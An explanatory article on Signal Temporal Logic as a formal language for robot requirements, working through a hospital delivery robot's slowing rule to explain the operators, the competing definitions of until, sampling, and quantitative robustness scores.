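# Signal Temporal Logic as a Language for Specifying Robot Behaviour

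## Robot requirements, signals and the origins of Signal Temporal Logic

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person, must behave over time. It dates from 2004 and was first used in industry for designing electronic circuits. Roboticists now use it to plan motion, test controllers in simulation and monitor robots while they run. An STL formula is either true or false of any given run, and a program can compute which.

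Suppose a hospital ward manager asks that a robot carrying medicines and linen along the corridors slow down near people. The request would be clear to ward staff, but the engineer programming the robot needs four details that it leaves out: how close a person must be to count as near, what speed counts as slow, how soon after a person comes near the robot must have finished braking, and how long it must stay slow. Without a speed limit, a robot that brakes from 1.5 m/s to 1.4 m/s has slowed down as asked. Without a duration, the engineer can't tell whether the robot may speed up the instant the person steps back or has to wait.

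Suppose the hospital settles the first two points and asks for 0.5 m/s whenever a person is nearer than 1.5 m. The timing is still unclear. A robot that travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² takes one second to slow to 0.5 m/s, and travels a metre in that time. If it starts to brake when a person standing straight ahead is 1.5 m away, it is half a metre from them by the time it reaches 0.5 m/s. The ward manager's sentence allows this if "slow down" means "start braking", but if it means "be slow", the robot has to brake earlier. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of mathematically rigorous techniques for robots that learn, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous. They say the first step in removing the ambiguity is to choose a formal model of the system, which means deciding what a behaviour consists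 of.

### Signals, traces, predicates and formulas

In STL, a behaviour consists of signals. A signal is one or more quantities given as a function of time. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, allow signals to have infinite or finite duration and to take real or true-or-false values. Two signals matter for the delivery robot: d(t), the distance in metres to the nearest person, and v(t), the robot's speed in metres per second. Whether its cargo door is open would be a true-or-false signal.

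A trace contains the values of all the signals throughout one recorded or simulated run. Here are a few instants from an invented trace in which a nurse steps out of a side room at 8 seconds and walks ahead of the robot.

| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d < 1.5? | v ≤ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | no | no |
| 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | yes | no |
| 8.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
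| 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 13.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | no | no |

The last two columns hold predicates. A predicate is a true-or-false test on the signals at one instant. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) write every predicate as a condition that some function of the signals is at least zero. The speed test then becomes 0.5 − v(t) ≥ 0.

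At 8.5 seconds the nurse is near and the robot is not yet slow. The two predicates are not enough to decide whether the robot is at fault, because that depends on how long it has had to brake and on what it does next. We can express these conditions in a formula, which joins predicates with the logical words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". The temporal operators can have a time window in seconds (the next section gives the exact meaning of formulas). One formula for the robot requires that, at every instant, if a person is nearer than 1.5 m, then the speed is at most 0.5 m/s at some instant within the next second. The trace in the table satisfies this formula. If the hospital allowed only half a second, the same trace would violate it, since the robot is still moving at 0.8 m/s at 8.5 seconds.

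A specification is one or more formulas that state what the hospital requires of the robot. Besides the slowing rule, this robot's specification would need at least one formula about deliveries.

### Verification and validation

A robot can meet its specification and still not do what the hospital wanted, so engineers check the specification as well as the robot. Verification means checking that the robot meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification captures what people want. In NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification answers "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" NASA's engineers verify a product against its approved requirements, generally in a controlled environment. They validate it under realistic or simulated conditions, against a document that describes how people will operate it.

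NASA asks the second question about a finished product. With a written formula, engineers can, at least in principle, ask it before the robot enters a corridor. STL researchers often call this earlier check "validation". For example, in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had people judge from formulas alone whether the agents in a simulated game would avoid harm and win.

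The delivery robot shows why one check cannot replace the other. Suppose it passes a patient on crutches at 0.5 m/s with ten centimetres to spare. A verification tool will correctly report that it obeyed the slowing rule, but the ward manager would object at once. The robot would also obey the rule if it spent the day on its charger in an empty storeroom, but it would deliver nothing. A proof that the robot meets its specification does not show that the specification is right, because the proof takes the formulas as given.

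### From program steps to measured quantities

The operators "always" and "eventually" entered computer science through the problem of proving correct programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems. In the 1970s the standard methods assumed that a program would stop, and they treated correctness as a relation between its input and output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed to judge non-stopping programs by what happens during a run. The model consists of a set of states, a relation that fixes which state may follow which, and an initial state. A run is then a sequence of states. Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of statement about runs. An invariance holds in every state, as when two programs must never both be inside a section of code that only one may enter at a time. An eventuality holds if, whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner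 or later, as when an operating system eventually grants every request.

This is the root of linear temporal logic, "linear" because its formulas describe single runs and not trees of possible runs. With "near" and "slow" as statements that are true or false in each state, an engineer can write the ward manager's request in it:

always (near → eventually slow)

Pnueli mentioned robot-driving programs among the systems that the model covers, provided only that they evolve in discrete steps. He left aside questions about quantities of time, such as whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

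That omission is serious for the hospital. Tumova and colleagues describe how to turn a robot's path into a sequence for linear temporal logic by recording which statements are true and adding a new entry each time that list changes. A delivery robot that brakes within a second of meeting a nurse gives the sequence "neither", "near", "near and slow". A robot that follows the nurse at full speed for two minutes before braking gives the same sequence, so no formula over these sequences can distinguish the two behaviours. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Timed Temporal Logics* that untimed logics can express the order of events but not the time between them.

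Metric temporal logics added the clock. They attach a time window to an operator, so that a formula can require a repair within five minutes of a problem, to take an example from Bouyer and colleagues. The robot's rule becomes:

always (near → eventually, within 0 to 1 seconds, slow)

The model of a run had to change as well. In 1996 Alur, Feder and Henzinger, in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, paired each state with the interval of real time for which it lasts, so that formulas could be evaluated at any instant and not only at the steps. They also found that if formulas may demand a response exactly five time units after a request, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable. Their logic, Metric Interval Temporal Logic, therefore bans time windows that consist of a single instant. It still permits "more than 4.9 and less than 5.1", or any finer tolerance.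 The restriction matters little in robotics, since nobody needs braking to finish at exactly one second.

In a metric logic, though, "near" and "slow" are still bare labels. Some piece of software outside the formula decides when each is true, and the numbers 1.5 and 0.5 sit there, where a person who reads the formula cannot see them. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, brought the numbers inside. STL keeps the time windows and replaces the labels with predicates over real-valued signals:

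always (d < 1.5 → eventually, within 0 to 1 seconds, v ≤ 0.5)

This step matters most to someone who wants to dispute the rule, because it puts the distance, the speed and the deadline in one line. A ward manager who thinks 1.5 m is too close can point to that number.

In 2004, the purpose of Signal Temporal Logic was monitoring, which means evaluating a formula on a trace. The work on circuits shows why this was attractive. In a later overview, Maler and Ničković described automatic verification of digital hardware as mature. Designers of chips that mix digital and analogue parts had little automatic verification. They simulated a design, often for hours or days to obtain a few nanoseconds of behaviour, and inspected the output with scripts handwritten for each case. A monitor treats the design as a black box and checks each simulated run against a formula. This catches faults but doesn't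 guarantee that none remain, because it covers only the simulated runs. Maler and Ničković applied the method to a flash memory and to a memory interface.

One of their examples applies to the hospital almost unchanged. A voltage-like signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, x must also settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units, and then stay there for at least 300. If the trigger is replaced with "a person comes within 1.5 m" and the narrower range with "speed at most 0.5 m/s", the formula specifies how soon the robot must slow down and how long it must stay slow, both of which the ward manager left open.

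Monitoring requires only a trace and a formula, so it can be used without knowing how the system works inside. This suits present-day robots, whose controllers are often neural networks that are hard to analyse. But it has the same weakness as in the circuit work, because finding no violations is evidence only about the corridors that the robot has driven down or that somebody thought to simulate.

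Some papers use the name STL loosely. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds its formulas from true-or-false propositions with time windows. Tumova and colleagues would classify such formulas as metric temporal logic, which they describe as STL with propositions in place of the threshold predicates. These formulas don't state how close counts as "near", so the reader has to trust whoever defined the term.

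### Present uses and two claims

Much of the current work is in robot planning. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to turn an instruction for a robot arm into one STL formula. A controller then moves the arm to satisfy the formula, while a monitor reports which requirement failed, when, and by what margin. On 49 combinations of task and constraint, the system finished safely 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a model that maps images and instructions straight to actions. The two systems differ in many ways besides the formula, so the experiments on a real tabletop offer a fairer comparison. In those, the competing system also planned with an explicit model but had no specification, and using the formula brought gains of up to 45 percentage points.

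*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses STL to state the operating constraints on robots that run on large general-purpose models. *Video2STL* (2026) uses recordings of expert locomotion to fill in the missing thresholds and time windows in an STL formula. Researchers who test automated vehicles write traffic rules as STL formulas and search simulations for a drive that breaks one.

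A recurring claim in this literature is that formulas are precise. Tumova and colleagues call rigorous, unambiguous specification essential, and STL fits this description. Once the signals and the formula are fixed, the verdict on a trace can be calculated, so two engineers who interpret "slow down near people" differently will still get the same verdict. But this precision does not extend to how the signals are measured. If the distance d(t) comes from a sensor that misses people in wheelchairs, the formula will give an exact verdict based on the wrong distance.

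The other claim is that formulas let people inspect a robot's behaviour in advance. Manganaris and colleagues suggest that formal methods could make opaque learned controllers transparent. Siu and colleagues, however, say that researchers often assert that people can interpret formulas but seldom test this. A formula can be precise and still be hard to interpret. The last version of the slowing rule requires a speed of at most 0.5 m/s at *some* instant within each second that follows. A robot could therefore stay beside a patient and obey the rule by dipping to 0.5 m/s for a moment once every second, speeding up in between. The formula unambiguously allows this, but a ward manager who approved it might well not have noticed.

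## What always, eventually and until say about a moving robot

The loophole in the slowing rule comes from the one-line definition of "eventually". The rest of the language takes only a few more lines to define, and with these definitions anyone who has a trace can check by hand, though slowly, whether the robot satisfied a formula.

### The grammar

An STL formula consists of predicates joined by "not", "and" and "until". Logicians write the grammar in one line, where φ stands for any formula and the vertical bars separate the ways of making one:

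φ ::= ⊤ | μ(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The symbol ⊤, used again below, is a formula that every trace satisfies at every instant. In the predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, x stands for the signals and μ is a function of them, such as 0.5 − v for the speed test. The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The numbers a and b bound the time window in seconds, with a ≤ b, and an operator without a window covers all time from now on. Because φ₁ and φ₂ can themselves be formulas of any length, temporal operators can be nested.

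"Or" and "if … then" are abbreviations. "φ₁ or φ₂" means that the two are not both false, or ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂). "If φ₁ then φ₂" means "not φ₁, or φ₂". So the rule "if a person is nearer than 1.5 m, the speed is at most 0.5 m/s" is the same formula as "the distance is at least 1.5 m or the speed is at most 0.5 m/s". The version with "or" sounds less natural but is easier to check against a table of numbers.

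### When a trace satisfies a formula

Whether a formula is true depends on when one evaluates it. The notation (x, t) ⊨ φ means that the trace x satisfies the formula φ at time t. The clauses below come from Tumova and colleagues.

A trace satisfies a predicate at time t if the predicate's function is at least zero at that time:

(x, t) ⊨ μ(x) ≥ 0 if and only if μ(x(t)) ≥ 0

It satisfies "not φ" exactly when it does not satisfy φ:

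(x, t) ⊨ ¬φ if and only if (x, t) ⊭ φ

It satisfies "φ₁ and φ₂" when it satisfies both at that same time:

(x, t) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ if and only if (x, t) ⊨ φ₁ and (x, t) ⊨ φ₂

It satisfies "φ₁ until φ₂" if φ₂ holds at some instant inside the time window, and φ₁ holds at every instant from now up to that one:

(x, t) ⊨ φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ if and only if there is a t″ in [t+a, t+b] with (x, t″) ⊨ φ₂, and (x, t′) ⊨ φ₁ for every t′ in [t, t″)

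The round bracket after t″ leaves out t″ itself, so φ₁ may stop holding at the very instant when φ₂ begins to hold.

If no time is specified, a trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at time 0. The formula "d ≥ 1.5 or v ≤ 0.5" has no temporal operator in front, so it restricts only the first instant of the run.

### Eventually and always

The grammar has no "eventually" and no "always", because both follow from "until". If ⊤ takes the place of φ₁ in the last clause, the requirement on the instants before t″ becomes empty, since every trace satisfies ⊤ all the time. What remains is that φ₂ holds at some instant in the window, which is the meaning of "eventually":

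F[a,b] φ = ⊤ U[a,b] φ

(x, t) ⊨ F[a,b] φ if and only if (x, t′) ⊨ φ for some t′ in [t+a, t+b]

"Always" takes two negations. A condition holds throughout a window if the window contains no instant at which it fails:

G[a,b] φ = ¬F[a,b] ¬φ

(x, t) ⊨ G[a,b] φ if and only if (x, t′) ⊨ φ for every t′ in [t+a, t+b]

The position of a negation changes what a formula requires. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must survey a kitchen, recharge, stay within wifi range and avoid an epoxy-coated floor. They write the last requirement as ¬G epoxy. By their own definition of G, this requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment, so a robot that drives across the floor and out the other side satisfies it. The requirement they describe in words is G ¬epoxy. Both formulas are grammatical, so a syntax checker would accept either.

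### One trace, two rules

Suppose a nurse walks towards the delivery robot, passes it and walks on. The robot records its distance and speed once a second from 0 to 6. Suppose also that the hospital is considering two rules. The immediate rule requires the robot to be slow at every instant when a person is near:

G[0,6](d ≥ 1.5 or v ≤ 0.5)

The delayed rule gives it two seconds to become slow:

G[0,4](d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,2](v ≤ 0.5))

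The table evaluates both from the inside out. It starts with the predicates and ends with the conditions that must hold at every second.

| Second | d (m) | v (m/s) | d ≥ 1.5 | v ≤ 0.5 | d ≥ 1.5 or v ≤ 0.5 | F[0,2](v ≤ 0.5) | d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,2](v ≤ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
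| 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | no | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | yes | no | yes | undecided | yes |

The trace violates the immediate rule because at second 3 the nurse is 1.4 m away and the robot is still moving at 0.7 m/s. One "no" in that column is enough, since "always" covers every instant. The trace satisfies the delayed rule because the inner window for second 3 runs until second 5, and the robot is down to 0.4 m/s at second 4.

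The verdict is only "yes" or "no", so it does not distinguish a robot that exceeds the limit by 0.2 m/s from one that passes the nurse at full speed. Telling them apart requires a numerical measure called robustness.

The table covers only seven readings of the run, but STL's definitions refer to every instant. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) assume that each value holds until the next sample. Under this assumption, the robot breaks the immediate rule from second 3 until just before second 4. Joining the readings with straight lines instead puts the violation between about 2.8 and 3.7 seconds, but the verdict is the same.

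Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) present *GradSTL*, a program for training neural networks with STL formulas. It evaluates formulas only at the sampled times, and they warn that the choice of those times can make a formula true or false of the same motion. If the robot in the corridor trace had recorded only seconds 0, 2, 4 and 6, every reading would pass the immediate rule and the record would not show the violation. An engineer who reports that a robot satisfied a formula should therefore also report how often the robot took readings.

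### How windows add up

The delayed rule stops at second 4 because its windows are nested, with the inner window starting again at each instant of the outer one. When evaluated at second 4, the inner window extends to second 6, the last reading in the trace.

Deshmukh and colleagues turn this into a procedure. It starts at the outside of the formula with time 0 and adds the window of each temporal operator on the way in, while "and", "or" and "not" leave the interval unchanged. When the procedure reaches a predicate, the resulting interval is the part of the trace where that predicate matters. For a formula of the form G[0,a](y > 0 → F[b,c](x > 0)), the signal y matters from 0 to a, and x from b to a + c. For the delayed rule, the distance matters from second 0 to second 4 and the speed from second 0 to second 6.

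Suppose a hospital requires that at every moment of an eight-hour shift, the robot visits the pharmacy within the next hour. The formula is G[0,28800] F[0,3600] pharmacy, and checking it in full requires a nine-hour trace because the two time bounds add. If the log ends with the shift, it may be impossible to judge whether the robot met the requirement during the last hour.

Often a monitor can reach a verdict before the full length has passed. The immediate rule is violated by second 3 whatever happens later, so a monitor could report the violation then. A monitor can also confirm early that a rule is satisfied. If the delayed rule covered G[0,6], checking it would in principle require speeds up to second 8. But the nurse is already more than 1.5 m away at seconds 5 and 6, so the "or" is true at those seconds whatever the robot does next. Deshmukh and colleagues used such early verdicts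 to stop simulations that typically ran for several hours. In most of their experiments this saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time, while the monitoring added less than 1%.

"Always" is refuted as soon as its condition fails, but confirming it generally takes the whole window. "Eventually" is confirmed as soon as its condition holds, and can be refuted only at the end of the window.

### Common patterns

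Most requirements on robots use a few formula shapes. The simplest is a deadline, such as F[0,300] pharmacy, which requires the robot to be at the pharmacy at some instant in the next five minutes. The robot does not have to stay there or do anything on arrival.

A response pattern adds a trigger, so whenever one thing happens, another must follow in time. In the delayed rule, the trigger is a nearby person and the response is the robot moving slowly. One response can satisfy the rule for many triggers. On the corridor trace, the slow reading at second 4 satisfies the rule at both second 3 and second 4. A robot can therefore obey the slowing rule with brief dips in speed.

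To close that loophole, the hospital can require the robot to hold the lower speed. The settling rule in the circuit example of Maler and Ničković does this. In symbols, it is:

↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1)

For the robot, with a one-second deadline and a three-second hold, the condition inside "always" becomes:

d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,1] G[0,3](v ≤ 0.5)

If a person is near, a slow spell of three seconds must begin within one second. Suppose the robot speeds up while a person is still beside it. The rule then fails at the instant just over a second earlier, because the speeding up would interrupt any three-second slow spell that began in the second after that instant. A brief dip in speed therefore no longer satisfies the rule.

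The arrow in the circuit formula marks the instant the trigger switches on. If the hospital put the same arrow on "a person is near", the robot would have to move slowly only for one period after the person arrived, and could then speed up beside them. Without the arrow, the requirement starts again at every instant the person stays near. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a system for translating English into STL, includes such operators for rising and falling signals, as well as "historically", which refers to the past. An engineer can use it to require that whenever the cargo door is open, the robot has been stationary for the past two seconds.

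Ordering calls for "until". Tumova and colleagues give a formula for three events in sequence:

(¬φ₃ U φ₂) ∧ (¬φ₂ U φ₁)

Let φ₁ be the robot's arrival on the ward, φ₂ a nurse scanning a badge and φ₃ the cargo door opening. The door must stay shut until a nurse scans a badge, and no nurse may scan one until the robot has arrived. Tumova and colleagues summarise the pattern as first φ₁, after that φ₂, and only after that φ₃, but their definition is a little looser. It does not require the door to open, so a robot that arrives, accepts the badge and keeps the door shut satisfies the formula. And because "until" leaves out its final instant, all three events may happen at once. To require the door to open, a hospital has to add F φ₃, preferably with a deadline.

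The last two patterns use the same two operators in opposite order. F G (reach and stay) means that the condition holds from some instant on. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Le, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is eventually inside a region and stays there for five time units, written F G[0,5] inside. G F (keep returning) means that at every instant, another visit lies ahead. The pharmacy requirement above has this form.

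Without time windows, F G ("eventually always") is stronger than G F ("always eventually"). A robot that parks on its charger for good satisfies both F G charger and G F charger, since it is on the charger at every later moment. A robot that returns once an hour to top up satisfies only G F charger.

When F and G have time windows, neither order implies the other. The corridor trace satisfies F[0,5] G[0,1](v ≤ 0.5) because the robot is slow at seconds 4 and 5. It violates G[0,4] F[0,2](v ≤ 0.5) because the robot has no slow reading from second 0 through second 2. A robot that is slow at seconds 0, 2, 4 and 6 and fast at the seconds between them violates the first formula, because it never has two slow readings in a row. It satisfies the second, because it is never more than a second from its next slow reading.

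### A robot waiting at a door

"Until" is the operator on which published definitions differ most. Suppose an automatic fire door crosses the corridor, with a line on the floor in front of it. The robot calls the door and must stay behind the line until the door is open, for which the engineer allows 30 seconds:

behind U[0,30] open

Suppose the door's motor has failed, and the robot stands motionless behind the line for the full 30 seconds, as it should. The trace still violates the formula, because the definition of "until" requires the door to be open at some instant, and it never opens. Logicians call this the strong form of "until".

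The weak form accepts a trace if the strong form holds or if the first condition simply never lapses. Adapted to the 30-second window, it becomes:

(behind U[0,30] open) or G[0,30] behind

The robot at the broken door satisfies weak until. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) defines weak until in the same way, but without time windows and for finite traces. In that paper, the two forms of until differ only in how they treat the end of the trace. *Certifying the LTL Formula p Until q in Hybrid Systems* (2021) defines both forms for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

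A recording may stop before the time allowed by a formula has passed. Suppose the log breaks off at second 20 with the robot waiting and the door shut. Maler and Ničković require the second condition to occur before the signal ends, so by their definition this log violates the strong formula, even though the door still had ten seconds to open. Deshmukh and colleagues describe two other ways to judge an unfinished trace. A trace passes on what they call the weak view if some continuation would satisfy the formula, and it fails on the strong view if some continuation would violate the formula. This log passes on the weak view and fails on the strong one.

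The right form of "until" depends on what the hospital wants to test. The strong form requires the door to open. That suits an acceptance test of the whole corridor, but it is unfair as a test of the robot, which would fail if the door stayed shut. The weak form tests only the robot's conduct. However, a robot can satisfy it by waiting at a broken door all night without delivering the linen, so the hospital also needs a delivery deadline. Neither form requires the robot to go through the door once it opens.

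The same choice affects the slowing rule. A three-second hold keeps the robot slow for a fixed time, even if the nurse left after one second. An engineer could tie the slow spell to the person instead:

d ≥ 1.5 or F[0,1]((v ≤ 0.5) U[0,60] (d ≥ 1.5))

The corridor trace satisfies this rule at every second. But if a patient walks beside the robot for two minutes, the robot violates the rule even though it crawls the whole way, because the patient doesn't move off within the window. Weak until avoids this violation because it doesn't require the patient to move off.

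Some planning methods replace "until" with a simpler formula. In *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) compute controllers from formulas, first rewriting φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ as G[0,b] φ₁ ∧ F[a,b] φ₂. Any motion that satisfies the replacement also satisfies the original, so the method is safe. In the fire door example, though, the replacement would keep the robot behind the line for the full 30 seconds even if the door opened after four.

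### Where definitions of until disagree

Papers differ on whether "until" requires the first condition to still hold at the instant when the second begins to hold. Yu and colleagues and Le and colleagues require this. Tumova and colleagues, *ReasonSTL* and *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) do not. Maler and Ničković do not require it either, and they also do not require the first condition to hold at the instant of evaluation.

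This difference hardly matters for the robot behind its line, because it can't cross the line instantaneously. It matters a lot when the two conditions exclude each other. For example, the formula (v > 0.5) U[0,6] (v ≤ 0.5) requires the robot to move at more than 0.5 m/s until it slows to 0.5 m/s or less. Under Tumova and colleagues' definition, the corridor trace satisfies the formula, with the change at second 4. Under Yu and colleagues' definition, no trace can satisfy it, because the speed at the instant of change would have to be both above 0.5 m/s and at most 0.5 m/s.

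The other detail is whether the first condition must hold before the time window opens. Suppose the fire door takes at least three seconds to open and should be open by the sixth, so the engineer writes behind U[3,6] open. Here is a trace on which the definitions disagree:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot behind the line | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
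| Door open | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The robot rolls over the line, backs up and then waits properly. Tumova and colleagues require "behind" from the instant of evaluation, second 0, so this trace violates the formula. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) restate dangerous highway situations as formulas in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*. They define "until" so that the first condition must hold only inside the window, so seconds 1 and 2 don't count and the trace satisfies the formula. If the door swings towards the robot, it could have hit the robot during those seconds.

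The difference does not affect the highway formulas of Reimann and colleagues, because they use "until" without a time window. Both definitions then check the first condition from the instant of evaluation. The difference could affect users of *GradSTL*, whose "until" also checks the first condition only from the opening of the window. Chevallier and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove their evaluation procedure correct relative to that definition. An engineer who learned "until" from Tumova and colleagues' survey could therefore get a verdict that is correct under *GradSTL*'s definition but wrong for the requirement they meant to express.

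Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine*, are unusually open about the choice. They note that the original "until" requires the first condition from the start, adopt the version that begins with the window for convenience, and explain how to recover the original by adding an "always" for the time before the window opens. The same addition protects the hospital:

G[0,3] behind ∧ (behind U[3,6] open)

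The trace above violates this formula under both definitions of when the waiting must begin. The longer formula also shows the early wait to a ward manager who has never seen either definition.

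## Measuring how far a motion meets or breaks a formula

Robustness replaces the verdict "satisfied" or "violated" with a number. A positive number means the trace satisfies the formula, a negative number means the trace violates it, and the size of the number gives a margin. Fainekos and Pappas defined robustness for metric temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). Donzé and Maler restated it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

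### Calculating robustness

Robustness has one clause for each way of building a formula. The notation ρ(φ, t) stands for the robustness of the formula φ at time t on a given trace. For a predicate, it is the value of the predicate's function:

ρ(μ(x) ≥ 0, t) = μ(x(t))

The function for the speed test is 0.5 − v, so a robot moving at 0.4 m/s scores +0.1 and one moving at 0.7 m/s scores −0.2.

"Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger:

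ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)

ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))

ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) = max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))

"Always" takes the lowest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest:

ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = min of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b]

ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = max of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b]

"Until" combines the two:

ρ(φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, t) = max over t″ in [t+a, t+b] of min(ρ(φ₂, t″), min of ρ(φ₁, t′) over t′ in [t, t″))

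Each instant t″ in the window could be the moment when φ₂ takes over. Its score is the smaller of φ₂'s value at t″ and φ₁'s lowest value before t″, and the value of the "until" formula is the highest of these scores. Suppose the robot waits 0.4 m behind the line at the fire door, which counts as open at a width of 1 m and opens to 1.3 m. The robot's margin is 0.4 and the door's is 0.3, so the formula's value is 0.3.

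The next table applies these clauses to the corridor trace. The immediate rule requires the robot to be slow whenever a person is near, and the delayed rule gives the robot two seconds to slow down.

| Second | d − 1.5 | 0.5 − v | Immediate rule: larger of the two | Best speed margin in the next 2 s | Delayed rule: larger of that and d − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
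| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | **−0.1** | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| 6 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | | |

Under "always", each rule's score is the lowest entry in its column. The immediate rule scores −0.1 and the delayed rule +0.1, so the motion breaks the first and meets the second, as found earlier.

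### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative, a property called soundness. It holds because each clause in the definition of robustness affects signs as the corresponding logical operator affects truth values. For example, the robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the robustness values of A and B, so it is positive only if both values are positive, just as "A and B" is true only if both parts are true.

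When the value is zero, the motion may or may not satisfy the formula. A robot moving at exactly 0.5 m/s scores zero on both v ≤ 0.5 and v < 0.5, although it satisfies only the first. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, but this convention fails once a formula contains "not". At 0.5 m/s, v ≤ 0.5 and its negation both score zero, so the convention would count both as satisfied, which is a contradiction.

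If a trace has robustness r, its verdict stays the same as long as every predicate's value changes by less than |r| at every instant. Fainekos and Pappas picture this as a tube around the trace, and every other trace inside the tube gets the same verdict. With a robustness of +0.1, the robot would still satisfy the delayed rule if every distance were wrong by 5 cm and every speed by 0.05 m/s. This margin protects the verdict against ordinary sensor noise, but not against a sensor that misses a person altogether.

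The same margin applies to the formula's thresholds, which is useful to someone who wants to dispute them. The trace would still satisfy the delayed rule if the hospital lowered the speed limit to 0.41 m/s, and it would satisfy the immediate rule if "near" meant within 1.4 m instead of 1.5 m.

A margin can also cover the gaps between readings. Fainekos and Pappas showed that a sampled trace can be enough to determine whether the continuous motion meets a formula, provided the signals cannot change more between readings than the robustness allows and the sampling and time windows satisfy some conditions. In the corridor log, which has one reading a second, the distance changes by up to a metre between readings, so a margin of 0.1 is far too small. If the robot took 50 readings a second and the distance changed by at most 2 m/s, it could change by only 4 cm between readings.

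A disturbance larger than the margin may change the verdict, but the score still cannot jump. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that robustness changes at most in proportion to the largest disturbance, provided that the values of the predicate functions do too. For the delivery robot's two predicates the factor is one, so an error of 0.2 in the readings changes the score by at most 0.2.

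The true margin can be larger than the score. Suppose a robot must always be between 1 m left and 2 m right of the corridor's centre line, or between 2 m left and 1 m right of it. On the centre line, each half of the formula has a margin of 1 m, so the "or" has a score of 1. But the two halves together allow the robot to drift 2 m either way. This example is adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, who found that the score is exact for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", with any "not" directly in front of a predicate. It is also exact for a violated formula built only from "or" and "eventually".

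### Units and scaling

The scores of −0.1 and +0.1 are in different units, so they do not show that one rule is broken by as much as the other is met. The immediate rule's score is in metres because it comes from the distance at second 3, and the delayed rule's score is in metres per second because it comes from the speed at seconds 4 and 5.

If an engineer gives the speed and its limit in km/h, the limit becomes 1.8 and the robot's slow readings become 1.44, so the delayed rule now scores 0.36, although the motion, the requirement and the verdict are unchanged. The immediate rule still scores −0.1, because the distance determines its score. If the engineer instead keeps the speed in m/s and gives distances in centimetres, the distance margin at second 3 becomes −10. The immediate rule then scores −0.2, because "or" takes the larger margin, which is now the speed margin.

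In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the maximum, which compares incompatible quantities when a formula mixes units, so the result has no direct physical meaning. The disturbance guarantee still holds, but the set of disturbances it covers depends on the units. In the original units, it allows errors of just under 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. With speed in km/h, it allows just under 0.36 m and the same 0.1 m/s.

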